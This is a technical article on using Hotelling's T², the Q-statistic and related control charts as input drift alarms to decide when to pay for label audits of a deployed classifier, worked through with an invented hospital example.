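# Using input drift alarms to decide when to audit a deployed model

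## Label audits and the three kinds of drift

Input drift monitoring compares the data a machine-learning model receives today with data from a period when its operators knew it worked. The comparison needs only the inputs, which the operator already has. Measuring the model's accuracy also requires labels, which are the true answers for each case. Labels usually take money or time to collect, often both, so an operator would like to collect them only when they have some reason to think the model has got worse. An operator can base an alarm on Hotelling's T² and the Q-statistic, two statistics that process engineers use to monitor factories. It is much less clear whether an alarm is a good reason to collect labels, or whether the absence of one is a good reason not to.

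A label audit measures a deployed model's accuracy by obtaining true labels for a sample of its recent cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that, if software issues the report on every chest X-ray it classifies as normal, radiologists should also report a random selection of those images. Otherwise no radiologist would read them, and the usual audits of discrepancies between readings would disappear. Waiting for reports of harm is a poor substitute, because hospitals report few of the adverse events that medical devices cause. The sample would reveal missed disease, but not healthy patients whom the software wrongly flagged, since it includes only images classified as normal. An audit of overall accuracy therefore has to draw at random from all the cases.

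Expert time is only part of what makes labels hard to get. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that in medicine, a system's own recommendation may alter the outcome that would have served as the label. For example, if a patient gets early treatment because of a warning and stays well, the warning looks like a mistake. The same review describes how Coombs and colleagues get labels with less work, using a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and comparing them with an imaging model's predictions. This yields plenty of labels, but the extraction can also go wrong, so a disagreement may come from an error in either model.

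Many operators seem to have no plan for monitoring their models after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a post-deployment surveillance plan. The paper adds that when deployed models are evaluated, clinicians commonly do it by hand and at irregular intervals.

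### The price of one audit

Suppose a hospital runs a diagnostic classifier that takes 20 measurements on each of 500 patients a day and returns "ill" or "healthy". (The numbers are invented.) Of the patients, 10% are ill. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom it flags, is 0.80, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears, is 0.95. Its accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

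0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.935

Each day, on average, the model flags 40 of the 50 ill patients, misses the other 10, and wrongly flags 22 or 23 of the 450 healthy ones, for a total of 32.5 errors.

The measurements in each class follow a normal distribution, and both classes have the same covariance, meaning the same spreads and correlations between measurements. The class means are 2.5 standard deviations apart along the direction that best separates the classes. A cut-off 1.64 standard deviations above the healthy mean misclassifies 5% of healthy patients. This cut-off is about 0.86 standard deviations below the ill mean, so it misclassifies about 20% of ill patients.

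A confirmed label costs $40. Labelling everybody would cost $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year, so the hospital has to sample, and a sample can mislead. Two probabilities describe this risk. The false-alarm rate, which statisticians call the Type I error rate, is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. Power is the probability of an alarm when a given change has occurred, or one minus the Type II error rate. Both terms apply to any alarm test, whether it uses labels or inputs. Power depends on the change, so a test may be good at catching a large fall in accuracy but nearly useless for catching a small one.

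Let the hospital worry about a fall from 93.5% to 90%. That is a bigger loss than it sounds. Errors rise from 32.5 to 50 a day, and a rule that declared every single patient healthy would also be right 90% of the time. Say the hospital accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, looks only for a fall and not for a rise (a one-sided test), and wants 80% power. The standard approximation for the number of labels is

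n = [(1.645 × √(0.935 × 0.065) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.035]² ≈ 354

The square roots are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong result, first at the old accuracy and then at the reduced one. The multipliers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that cut off 5% and 20%. The denominator is the drop in accuracy the hospital wants to detect. At $40 each, 354 labels cost $14,160.

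The hospital draws 354 recent patients at random, confirms their diagnoses and counts the classifier's errors. It should expect 23 errors if nothing has changed and about 35 if accuracy has dropped to 90%. If it finds 31 or more, it concludes that accuracy has dropped. With the same sample, it has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a drop to 92%. Small drops are expensive to detect because the number of labels needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the drop. Detecting a drop half as large, to 91.75%, takes 1,326 labels and costs $53,040.

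The $14,160 audit is too small to measure sensitivity precisely. A random sample of 354 patients contains about 35 ill ones, and an estimate of 0.80 from 35 patients has a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. Dolin and colleagues add that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients. The hospital could not save money by relying on whatever labels happen to arrive. If doctors run the confirmatory test only on flagged patients, they will learn that 64% of the flags are right but will never hear of the ten ill patients a day whom the classifier missed. Labels may also arrive late. If a diagnosis takes four weeks to confirm, 14,000 more patients pass through before the audit has a result.

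### What operators watch instead

Because labels are so expensive, a signal that comes free with the data is attractive. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical models, recommends tracking input statistics, the model's confidence and the distribution of its predicted risks while true labels are missing, along with periodic revalidation on newly collected patients. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists several working examples from medical imaging, including CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations until the total crosses a limit, and CheXstray, which combines image metadata, predicted probabilities and a compressed representation of each X-ray into a single drift score.

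The broadest survey of practice is *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 94 sources on monitoring in live systems, 37 of them academic and 57 from the "gray" literature of preprints, technical reports and tool websites. The sources most often cover operational performance (latency, error rates, cost), safety, feature drift (a change in the distribution of the inputs) and prediction drift (a change in the distribution of the model's outputs). Predictive performance against real outcomes also gets substantial attention. Changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes get the least, with only two sources. That is very few, although the count probably exaggerates the neglect because 38 of the sources deal only with generative AI, where teams rely more on judging the generated text itself.

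*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review by much the same team, is more relevant to classifiers like the hospital's because it excludes language models. It covers 136 studies, nearly half of which needed no true labels for their monitoring. For input drift, 19 studies use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the distribution of one measurement with its reference distribution. Only two use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes all the measurements together and is squared in Hotelling's T². The difference matters for the hospital because if two of its 20 measurements stopped moving together while each kept its usual distribution, 20 separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests would miss the change.

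The popularity of input alarms is not evidence that they work. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live production. Practitioners complain of false and badly prioritised alerts. Monitoring is no more developed in clinical AI. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 25 reviews and found that monitoring was almost routinely recommended, but that methods were weakly standardised and there was no agreement on how large a change should prompt action. Evidence from systems in routine care was sparse.

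Naveed and colleagues also describe a basic difficulty, which is that inputs can change without hurting the model's performance, and performance can fall even when the inputs stay the same. Distinguishing the ways data can change helps explain both cases.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Write X for a patient's measurements and Y for the true diagnosis. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. It factors in two ways:

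P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

Here P(X) is the distribution of measurements among all patients, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each diagnosis given a patient's measurements. P(Y) is the proportion of ill and healthy patients, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of measurements within each group. An input monitor measures only P(X), but the accuracy of a fixed classifier depends on the joint distribution P(X,Y).

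In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the hospital opens a branch next to a retirement village and its patients are suddenly older. Their measurements differ from those in the reference data, but patients with any given set of measurements are still as likely to be ill as before. Accuracy may fall if many of the new patients are close to the cut-off where the classifier makes most of its mistakes, but it may equally improve.

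In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. Dolin and colleagues give the flu season as their example. More people are ill in January than in June, but a flu patient looks the same in both months. P(X) also changes, because more patients have the measurements typical of illness, and P(Y|X) changes too. When 10% of the hospital's patients are ill, a patient exactly at the classifier's cut-off has about a 23% chance of being ill; when 20% are ill, a patient with the same measurements has about a 40% chance.

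Concept drift, in the sense that matters for accuracy, is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. For example, if a professional body lowers the reading at which doctors diagnose high blood pressure, some patients change from healthy to ill even though their readings are the same. Label shift also counts as concept drift under this definition. The overlap is awkward but harmless as long as "label shift" refers only to cases where P(X|Y), the probability of each input given the label, stays the same. The new guideline is not label shift because it moves patients from the healthy group to the ill group, which changes the typical reading in each.

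Other authors use "concept drift" much more broadly. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) defines it as any change in the distribution that generates the data. It separates "real" drift, a change in P(Y|X), from "virtual" drift, a change in P(X), and notes that some writers reserve the term concept drift for the real kind. Dolin and colleagues are stricter still and require that P(X) stay fixed while P(Y|X) changes. A method that "detects concept drift without labels" may therefore detect concept drift in the wide sense, by picking up changes in P(X), but miss it in the strict sense. If the input distribution has not changed, a test computed only from the inputs has power equal to its false-alarm rate, so it does no better than chance. "Label drift" is also ambiguous. The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues uses it for a shift in the model's predictions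 in one passage and a shift in the true labels in another.

### The rule under test

Dolin and colleagues treat a change in the data and a loss of performance as separate hypotheses, each with its own test. The null hypothesis for the data is that the distribution is the same before and after deployment. The null hypothesis for performance is that accuracy has fallen by no more than a tolerance the user sets. Their workflow tests performance only if the data have changed significantly. However, the first stage includes a test for concept drift, which compares labelled samples. A hospital that wants to label nothing until an alarm goes off has to leave out that test and keep only the part of the stage that uses inputs.

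Under this rule, the hospital audits the model only when the inputs raise an alarm. Monitoring the inputs is cheap, but false alarms lead to unnecessary audits. An alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate, checked once a day, will go off three to four times a year when nothing is wrong. At $14,160 per audit, those false alarms cost the hospital about $52,000 a year. If the alarm has low power, there can be weeks or months of extra misdiagnoses during which nobody sees a reason to buy labels.

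## How Hotelling's T² and the Q-statistic are computed

The statistic behind an input alarm and its control limit, the value above which the alarm goes off, determine how often the alarm is false and how often it catches a real change. Harold Hotelling introduced T² in 1931 as a version of Student's t-test for several measurements at once. In 1947 he applied it to quality control, using test data from bombsights. Factories already had control charts for single measurements, which Walter Shewhart had developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s (Nascimento, Batista and colleagues, 2026, *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0*). The Q-statistic came later, after engineers had begun to summarise many sensors with a few principal components and needed to know when a reading no longer fitted the summary. J. Edward Jackson and Govind Mudholkar published the standard control limit for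 Q in 1979.

Both statistics need reference data. Suppose the hospital has measurements from 50,000 patients, taken on 100 days when it knew its classifier was working. It uses these to compute the mean of each of the 20 measurements and their covariance matrix S, a 20 × 20 table of the variance of each measurement and the covariance of each pair.

### The distance of one input

For an input x with p measurements, Hotelling's T² is

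T² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the reference mean, S⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix and the raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. (For images, the p numbers are usually features that a neural network extracts.) With a single measurement, the formula reduces to the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the mean. With several, it also takes account of which combinations of values are rare.

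Two measurements are enough to show this. Let both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The formula becomes

T² = (x₁² − 1.8x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

A patient with the values (2, 2) is high on both measurements, which is fairly common when the two move together, and has a T² of 4.2. A patient with (1.5, −1.5) has a T² of 45, even though each value is closer to the mean and about 13% of patients are at least that far from it on any one measurement. T² is so high because the two values are far from the mean in opposite directions, which almost never happens.

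If the data follow a normal distribution and the hospital knows the true mean and covariance, T² follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, which determines the limit. Nascimento and colleagues show that for two measurements the limit is 2 ln(1/α), where α is the false-alarm rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the limit is 9.21, so (1.5, −1.5) raises an alarm and (2, 2) does not.

Separate 1% limits on the two measurements, at 2.58 standard deviations either side of the mean, would flag neither patient, but they would flag (2.7, 2.7), whose T² is only 7.7. False alarms also accumulate across separate limits. If the hospital ran a 1% chart for each of 20 independent measurements, 18% of ordinary patients would set off at least one.

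In practice the hospital has to estimate the mean and covariance from m reference inputs, and the limit for a new input rises to

p(m + 1)(m − 1) / [m(m − p)] × F(α; p, m − p)

where F(α; a, b) is the value that an F-distribution with a and b degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α. With 50,000 reference patients and 20 measurements, the correction makes no practical difference, and the 1% limit is about 37.6 either way. It matters a great deal for small reference sets. With two measurements and 30 reference patients, the correct limit is 11.7. If the hospital used 9.21 anyway, 2.3% of ordinary patients would raise an alarm instead of 1%. Nascimento and colleagues give a similar warning about a chart of their own, which they demonstrate on reference samples of only 30 and 28 observations.

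### Retained components and the residual

The T² of 45 comes from dividing by a small number. Principal component analysis makes this easier to see. It rotates the data onto new axes, called components, so that the first component points in the direction in which the data vary most, the second in the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. In the two-variable example, the first component runs along (1, 1) and has a variance of 1.9. The second runs along (1, −1) and has a variance of 0.1. If t₁ and t₂ are an input's positions on the two components, then

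T² = t₁²/1.9 + t₂²/0.1

For (1.5, −1.5), t₁ is 0 and t₂² is 4.5, so T² is 4.5/0.1 = 45. If the hospital had underestimated the smaller variance as 0.05, T² would have been 90. Estimates of the smallest variances tend to be too low when there are many measurements and few reference inputs. If one measurement is an exact combination of others, the smallest variance is zero and the inverse does not exist.

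The usual remedy is to keep only the first k components, compute T² from those, and measure everything else with the Q-statistic:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + tₖ²/λₖ

Q = ‖(I − P)(x − μ)‖² = tₖ₊₁² + … + tₚ²

Each λ is the variance of one component, and P is the matrix that projects an input onto the retained components. Q is the squared length of the part of the input outside the retained components. Computing Q does not involve dividing by variances, so small, badly estimated variances cannot inflate it. The limits for T² are the same as before, with k in place of p.

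Q needs a different limit because it adds up squared values with unequal variances. Jackson and Mudholkar looked for a power of Q that is approximately normal, took its upper limit from the normal distribution, and converted the result back. Huang, Al-Azzawi and Brani (2014), in *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection*, a tutorial on finding unusual traffic in computer networks, give the formula:

Q limit = φ₁ [c√(2φ₂h₀²)/φ₁ + φ₂h₀(h₀ − 1)/φ₁² + 1]^(1/h₀)

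h₀ = 1 − 2φ₁φ₃/(3φ₂²)

Here φ₁ is the sum of the variances of the discarded components, φ₂ is the sum of the squares of those variances, and φ₃ is the sum of their cubes. The constant c is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, c is 2.326.

If the example keeps one component, the only discarded variance is 0.1. Then φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, h₀ is 1/3, and the limit is 0.66. With a single discarded component, the exact limit is 0.1 times the chi-squared limit of 6.63, which matches to two decimal places.

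| Patient | T², both components (limit 9.21) | T², one component (limit 6.63) | Q, one component kept (limit 0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 45 | 0 | 4.5 |

With one component kept, the unusual patient has a T² of exactly zero, and only Q raises an alarm.

There is no single rule for choosing k. Many operators keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%. Huang and colleagues describe a method that checks the components in order until it finds one on which some reference input lies three standard deviations from the mean, then treats that component and all later ones as abnormal. The choice of k then depends on a few extreme reference inputs, which is a weakness if somebody has tampered with the reference data. In the three networks they show, the first three or four components captured most of the variance in traffic. An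 unusual flow between two points in a network adds a little traffic to several links at once. The increase may be hardly visible on any one link, but the retained components do not reproduce the combination, so Q rises.

### Changes that each statistic misses

Q does not change when inputs shift only along the retained components, however large the shift is. In the example, Q would miss any shift along (1, 1), such as an instrument fault that raises both measurements equally. T² computed from the retained components does not change when inputs shift only along the discarded ones. An operator who has discarded any components therefore needs both statistics.

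Most changes fall partly inside the retained components and partly outside. Suppose a fault adds an amount f to an input in the direction θ, where θ has length 1. Huang and colleagues give a condition under which Q is sure to exceed its limit:

f > 2δ / ‖(I − P)θ‖

where δ is the square root of the limit for Q and the denominator is the length of the part of θ that lies outside the retained components. The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the input was already just under the limit and the fault pushes it back through zero and out the other side. In the example δ is 0.81. A fault along (1, −1) lies entirely outside the retained component, so Q is sure to catch it once f passes 1.6. If only one of the two measurements goes wrong, it has to be off by 2.3 standard deviations. For a fault along (1, 1) the denominator is zero and no size is enough. The condition is cautious, and Q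 will often catch smaller faults, but not reliably.

Computing T² from all the components covers every direction but spreads the test's sensitivity across all of them. For a single patient with 20 measurements, a shift must be about 5.3 standard deviations long, measured by the square root of T², to have an 80% chance of raising an alarm at the 1% limit. Few realistic changes are that large, which is the main reason to look at many patients together.

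### From one patient to a day's batch

The average of n patients varies much less than a single patient does, so a small shift in the average stands out. For a batch mean x̄, again with a known mean and covariance,

T² = n (x̄ − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄ − μ)

and the limit is still the chi-squared value with p degrees of freedom. Q works the same way. The operator computes it from the batch mean, multiplies by n and keeps the same limit.

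Navarro-Cerdán, Ortiz Castelló and Millán Escrivá (2024), in *Comparison of Off-the-Shelf Methods and a Hotelling Multidimensional Approximation for Data Drift*, use a version that allows for error in the reference mean as well. It replaces n by nm/(n + m) and S by a covariance pooled from the batch and the reference data. The limit is then

p(n + m − 2) / (n + m − p − 1) × F(α; p, n + m − p − 1)

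For the hospital's daily batch of 500 patients and its 50,000 reference patients, this limit is also about 37.6. If the mean shifts by 0.24 standard deviations, the chance of an alarm that day is 80%. Testing a single patient gives the same chance only if the shift is 5.3 standard deviations. If the hospital knew in advance which direction to watch, a test in that direction alone could detect a shift of 0.15 standard deviations with the same probability.

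Navarro-Cerdán and colleagues compare their batch T² with four tests that take one variable at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises tests compare whole distributions, Welch's t-test compares means, and the Mann–Whitney U test compares ranks. The researchers used 10,000 synthetic points with two normally distributed variables, keeping 7,000 for reference and adding normal noise to the other 3,000 for testing. They tried 42 combinations of the noise's mean and standard deviation on each variable alone and then on both. The table gives some of the p-values, where a value under 0.05 counts as detection. Sizes are in standard deviations of the original variable. Where both variables changed, the one-variable tests give a p-value for each.

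| Change | Batch T² | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Cramér–von Mises | Welch | Mann–Whitney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean up 0.08, one variable | 0.030 | 0.067 | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Mean up 0.08, both variables | 0.003 | 0.067 and 0.072 | 0.026 and 0.054 | 0.014 and 0.039 | 0.016 and 0.034 |
| Noise of size 1, no shift in its mean, one variable | 0.84 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
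| Noise of size 1, mean up 0.10, one variable | 0.22 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

When only one variable shifts, T² does slightly worse than Welch's test, because including the unchanged variable reduces its power. When both shift, T² combines the evidence and gives a much smaller p-value than any of the separate tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test easily detected noise that doubled the variable's variance without changing its mean, but T² did not. Noise can also hide a shift in the mean from T². An increase of 0.10 in the mean gave a p-value of 0.004 without extra noise and 0.22 with it.

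The comparison is a weak guide to real data, as the paper partly acknowledges. It describes no correlation between the two variables, so it never tries a shift that goes against a correlation, where a joint test should do best. With a correlation of 0.9, moving the two means by 0.08 in opposite directions would produce a squared distance 19 times as large as moving both up the same distance would. The published p-values are also larger than the stated design implies. With 7,000 and 3,000 points, a shift of 0.10 should give Welch's test a p-value below 0.00001, but the paper reports 0.0019. Either the samples or the shifts were smaller than stated, although this affects all five tests alike.

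The method also attributes a percentage of the drift to each variable. An operator should look at these percentages only after an alarm, because the method produces them even when there is no drift. In one example with no drift and a p-value of 0.85, it attributed 95% to one of the two variables.

The batch mean also does not reliably reveal changes in correlation. If the two measurements in the earlier example became independent, their means would stay at zero. The daily average would scatter more widely along (1, −1), but this would push the batch T² over its 1% limit on only about 35% of days. Among individual patients, about 42% would exceed the 1% limit for Q each day. A hospital can catch changes of this kind by counting how many of the day's patients exceed the individual limits. With 500 patients and a 1% limit, it should expect five, and a count of 12 or more would happen by chance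 on only about one day in 200. Each extra alarm adds its own false alarms, so a hospital that wants a total false-alarm rate of 1% a day has to divide that 1% among the batch T², the batch Q and the counts.

### Average run length and slow drift

Operators often describe a daily alarm by its average run length, the average number of days until the first alarm. If nothing changes and the days are independent, this is 1/α, where α is the daily false-alarm rate, or 100 days for a rate of 1%. The actual wait varies widely. At a 1% rate, there is a 26% chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days and a 50% chance within 69 days.

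After a lasting change, the average run length is one divided by the power. A shift that the daily test detects with 80% power takes 1.25 days to find on average. Small shifts take much longer. If the hospital's mean moves by 0.05 standard deviations and stays there, T² has only a 1.8% chance of exceeding the limit each day, so the average wait is 55 days. Because false alarms occur about every 100 days, an alarm is only weak evidence of such a shift.

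Many small deviations in the same direction are better evidence than any one of them, and an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart adds them up. S. W. Roberts introduced it for single measurements in 1959, and Cynthia Lowry and colleagues extended it to several in 1992. Each day the operator mixes the new batch mean into a running average:

zₜ = w x̄ₜ + (1 − w) zₜ₋₁

starting from the reference mean. The weight w is between 0 and 1, and smaller weights give a longer memory. The chart then computes a T² for the running average. Once it has been going for a while, this is

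T² = n (2 − w)/w × (zₜ − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (zₜ − μ)

The factor (2 − w)/w corrects for the lower variance of the running average. With w = 0.1 it equals 19, so the running average is as precise as the mean of 19 days, or 9,500 patients. After the same shift of 0.05, the T² computed from the running average has an even chance of exceeding the 37.6 limit on about the twentieth day. Averaging also helps detect drift that builds up over months, although the running average lags behind it. For a steady drift and w = 0.1, the lag settles at nine days.

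Because the running average is more precise, the reference mean has to be more precise too. An average of 50,000 patients is practically exact when the hospital compares it with an average of 500, but not when it compares it with the equivalent of 9,500. Consecutive values of the running average also share most of their data, so false alarms come in clusters and the average run length is no longer 1/α. Operators usually simulate the chart and choose the limit that gives the run length they want.

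### When the data are not normal or not independent

All these limits assume normal data and independent observations. Nascimento and colleagues note that data from several measurements rarely follow a normal distribution in practice. Heavy tails harm single-input alarms the most. Suppose two measurements follow a multivariate Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution with the same covariance. A limit meant to give 1% false alarms then gives 3%, or about 10% with 20 such measurements.

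The hospital's data are not exactly normal because they mix ill and healthy patients, but the effect is slight. A 1% limit would flag roughly 0.8% of the healthy patients and 3% of the ill ones, or about 1% overall. Non-normality matters even less for batch means, since the average of 500 independent patients is close to normal even when the individual patients' data are not.

Dependence causes more trouble for batch means. Suppose a factor that varies from day to day, such as instrument calibration or the mix of referrals, shifts the measurements of all of that day's patients together. Suppose also that this shift accounts for only 0.2% of the variance between patients and has the same correlations among the measurements. Nobody would notice it in a single patient, but it doubles the variance of the daily mean. The nominal 1% limit then produces false alarms on 54% of days.

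A hospital can fix this by treating each day as one observation. It computes the covariance of its 100 reference daily means directly, instead of dividing the covariance between patients by 500, and uses the single-input F limit with m = 100. The detector then treats ordinary variation between days as normal. The limit rises from 37.6 to about 53 because 100 days are not many for estimating a 20 × 20 matrix, and the detector loses some power. Keeping fewer components reduces this loss. The fix does not help if consecutive days resemble each other, as in a long epidemic, because 100 such days carry less information than 100 independent ones.

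When measurements are not normally distributed, Navarro-Cerdán and colleagues suggest replacing each value with the value at the same percentile of a normal distribution. Each measurement is then normally distributed, but their joint distribution is not necessarily normal. Nascimento and colleagues object that the chart no longer corresponds to the original units after a transformation, which makes an alarm harder to interpret. They instead fit a suitable distribution to each measurement and join these with a copula, a function that describes how the measurements depend on one another. The chart raises an alarm when a new input is less probable under the fitted model than 99% of ordinary inputs. If the data are normally distributed with known parameters, this alarm is identical to Hotelling's T². However, the operator has to choose the right copula, and the results on run length still assume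 that observations are independent over time.

The hospital can also set the alarm threshold without fitting a distribution. It sets aside 99 more days on which the classifier was working, computes T² for each, and raises an alarm only when today's T² is higher than all 99. If today comes from the same distribution as those days and all 100 days are independent, each is equally likely to have the highest T², so the false-alarm rate is 1% whatever that distribution is. The same method works for Q or any other statistic the hospital has fixed beforehand.

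The alarm is equivalent to a p-value of 1% or less. In *Statistical process control via p-values*, Nguyen and Wang (2026) prove lower bounds on the average run length, which here is the average number of days until the first false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm stays at or below α whatever happened on earlier days, the average run length is at least 1/α. If each day's p-value is valid only on its own, and the days may depend on each other in any way, it is at least 1/(2α) + 1/2. With α at 1%, these bounds are 100 and 50.5 days. The hospital would have to rely on the lower one because it compares every new day with the same 99 old days, so a limit that happened to come out low would cause repeated false alarms.

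In their simulations, the real run lengths were usually well above the guarantee. In one series, consecutive values had a correlation of 0.5, and a 1% chart that ignored this correlation averaged 120 periods before its first false alarm, compared with a guarantee of 50.5. The dependence did no harm because the distribution of each single value was known. In the hospital's 54% example, the distribution assumed for the daily mean was wrong, so theorems about valid p-values don't apply.

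Nguyen and Wang also construct EWMA-like charts that average p-values and keep the guarantee. The averaging has to allow for the worst possible dependence between p-values, so the charts are extremely conservative. In one test, with 50 reference observations and a 5% alarm level, the unsmoothed chart gave its first false alarm after 86 periods on average, while a version that put half the weight on the newest p-value took about 33,000. When the mean moved by half a standard deviation, the unsmoothed chart detected the change in about three periods and the smoothed one in 85.

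Much of this delay is due to the looseness of the guarantee, and smoothing may still be worthwhile. A version with 90% of the weight on the newest p-value, also at the 5% level, averaged about 2,000 periods before a false alarm and about six before detecting the same shift. The unsmoothed chart at the 1% level averaged about 1,500 and 36 periods, respectively. These averages come from only 100 runs, and the figure of 36 has a standard error of 24, so the advantage of smoothing is uncertain. To get a useful chart, a hospital would still have to simulate the method on its own reference data to find which nominal level gives a tolerable run length, although the guarantee was meant to make this unnecessary.

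## Images, text and other inputs with hundreds of dimensions

T² suits the hospital's classifier because the classifier uses only 20 measurements and the hospital has 50,000 reference patients. If the hospital also wanted to monitor its chest X-rays, even a modest 256 × 256 image would have 65,536 pixel values, and their covariance matrix would have about 2.1 billion distinct entries. The hospital has fewer reference images than each image has pixels. As *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) explains, the estimated covariance matrix then has no inverse, so the hospital cannot compute T².

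More images would not help much, because the distance between two images in pixel values has little to do with what they show. If a patient stands slightly further to the left, thousands of pixels change without affecting the diagnosis, while a small tumour may change only a few dozen. Text doesn't have a fixed number of values. If an operator counts words instead, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share no words, while "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have identical counts.

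### From pixels and words to embeddings

Operators usually run each input through a neural network and keep the output of one of its last layers. This output, called an embedding, is a list of fixed length, often several hundred numbers, and inputs with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. The operator then computes T² from the embeddings as if they were ordinary measurements. For example, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for unsafe prompts to language models, averages the vectors that a late layer produces for the words of a prompt. It computes the Mahalanobis distance from this average to the typical safe prompt and to the typical unsafe one, and flags the prompt as unfamiliar if both distances exceed the same threshold.

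The Q-statistic also carries over. An operator can apply principal component analysis to the embeddings, or replace it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The reconstruction error is

E = (1/p) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₚ − x̂ₚ)²]

where x̂ is the rebuilt input. If principal components do the rebuilding, E is simply Q divided by p.

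An autoencoder can fit data that no flat set of components fits well, but its blind spots are harder to find than Q's, which lie along the retained components. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that an autoencoder can perfectly rebuild inputs far from all its training data. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) explains that this happens because training lowers the error on normal inputs but doesn't constrain it elsewhere.

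A high error can also have several causes. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, scores 600 galaxy images of 4,096 pixels each and examines the eight with the largest errors. Five show galaxies close together and two show a single galaxy that fills the frame. Tilted frame edges, which have nothing to do with galaxies, contribute to the error in three images.

### Estimating a large covariance matrix

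If the hospital's network turns each X-ray into 768 numbers, a common size for embeddings, the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, compared with 210 for the 20 measurements. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) identifies this growth as the main difficulty with T², since estimating so many entries requires a very large number of inputs.

Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. If the hospital estimates the matrix from 1,000 X-rays, the variances of the estimated components will range from about 0.015 to 3.5, compared with about 0.77 to 1.26 for 50,000 X-rays. With 1,000 reference images, the underestimated variances raise the average T² of an ordinary new X-ray from 768 to about 3,300, so the chi-squared limit of 862 would flag almost every patient. The F limit corrects the false alarms, but it can't restore the lost power. *A More Powerful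 Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (2011) describes earlier work by Bai and Saranadasa, who proved that T² loses power as the dimension approaches the number of inputs.

One remedy is to add a small constant to every variance, so that none is close to zero. Another is to "shrink" the covariance matrix by averaging it with a simpler one. *TrajGuard* (2026), a detector of harmful requests to language models, keeps only the main principal components and then shrinks their covariance matrix. A more drastic method, which *Diagonal Likelihood Ratio Test for Equality of Mean Vectors in High-Dimensional Data* (2017) describes as popular, is to ignore the correlations altogether. That would miss the earlier patient with the values (1.5, −1.5), who was unusual only because of the correlation.

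It is usually worth trying to keep the correlations. *A Neighborhood-Assisted Hotelling's T² Test for High-Dimensional Means* (Li, Qiu and Li, 2017) considers tests that add up squared differences after rescaling the data by some power of the covariance matrix. It proves that, under certain conditions, T² with the true covariance is the most powerful of these tests, and that a version with a regularised estimate can match it.

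If conditions vary from day to day, the hospital can estimate the covariance only from its 100 daily means. These are far too few for 768 dimensions, so the hospital has to reduce the number of dimensions or regularise heavily. It also has to set the control limit from held-out days.

### How power falls with dimension

Perfect knowledge of the covariance would still leave a problem. If the mean of the inputs shifts by δ, the power of the batch T² depends on the number of variables and on the noncentrality:

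noncentrality = n δᵀ S⁻¹ δ

This is the batch size times the squared length of the shift in standard deviations. For 500 patients and a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, it is 500 × 0.04 = 20. The table shows the chance of detecting this shift at a 1% false-alarm rate if the hospital knows the true mean and covariance.

| Variables | Average T², no change | Average T² after the change | 1% limit | Chance of an alarm |
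|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21 | 6.6 | 97% |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 37.6 | 56% |
| 100 | 100 | 120 | 135.8 | 17% |
| 768 | 768 | 788 | 862 | 3.5% |

The change adds 20 to the average T² however many variables there are. But the standard deviation of T² when nothing has changed is √(2p), which rises from about 6 with 20 variables to 39 with 768, so the change becomes much harder to detect. To restore the 56% chance of detection with 768 variables, the hospital would need a noncentrality of about 101, which means pooling about 2,500 patients or waiting for a shift more than twice as large.

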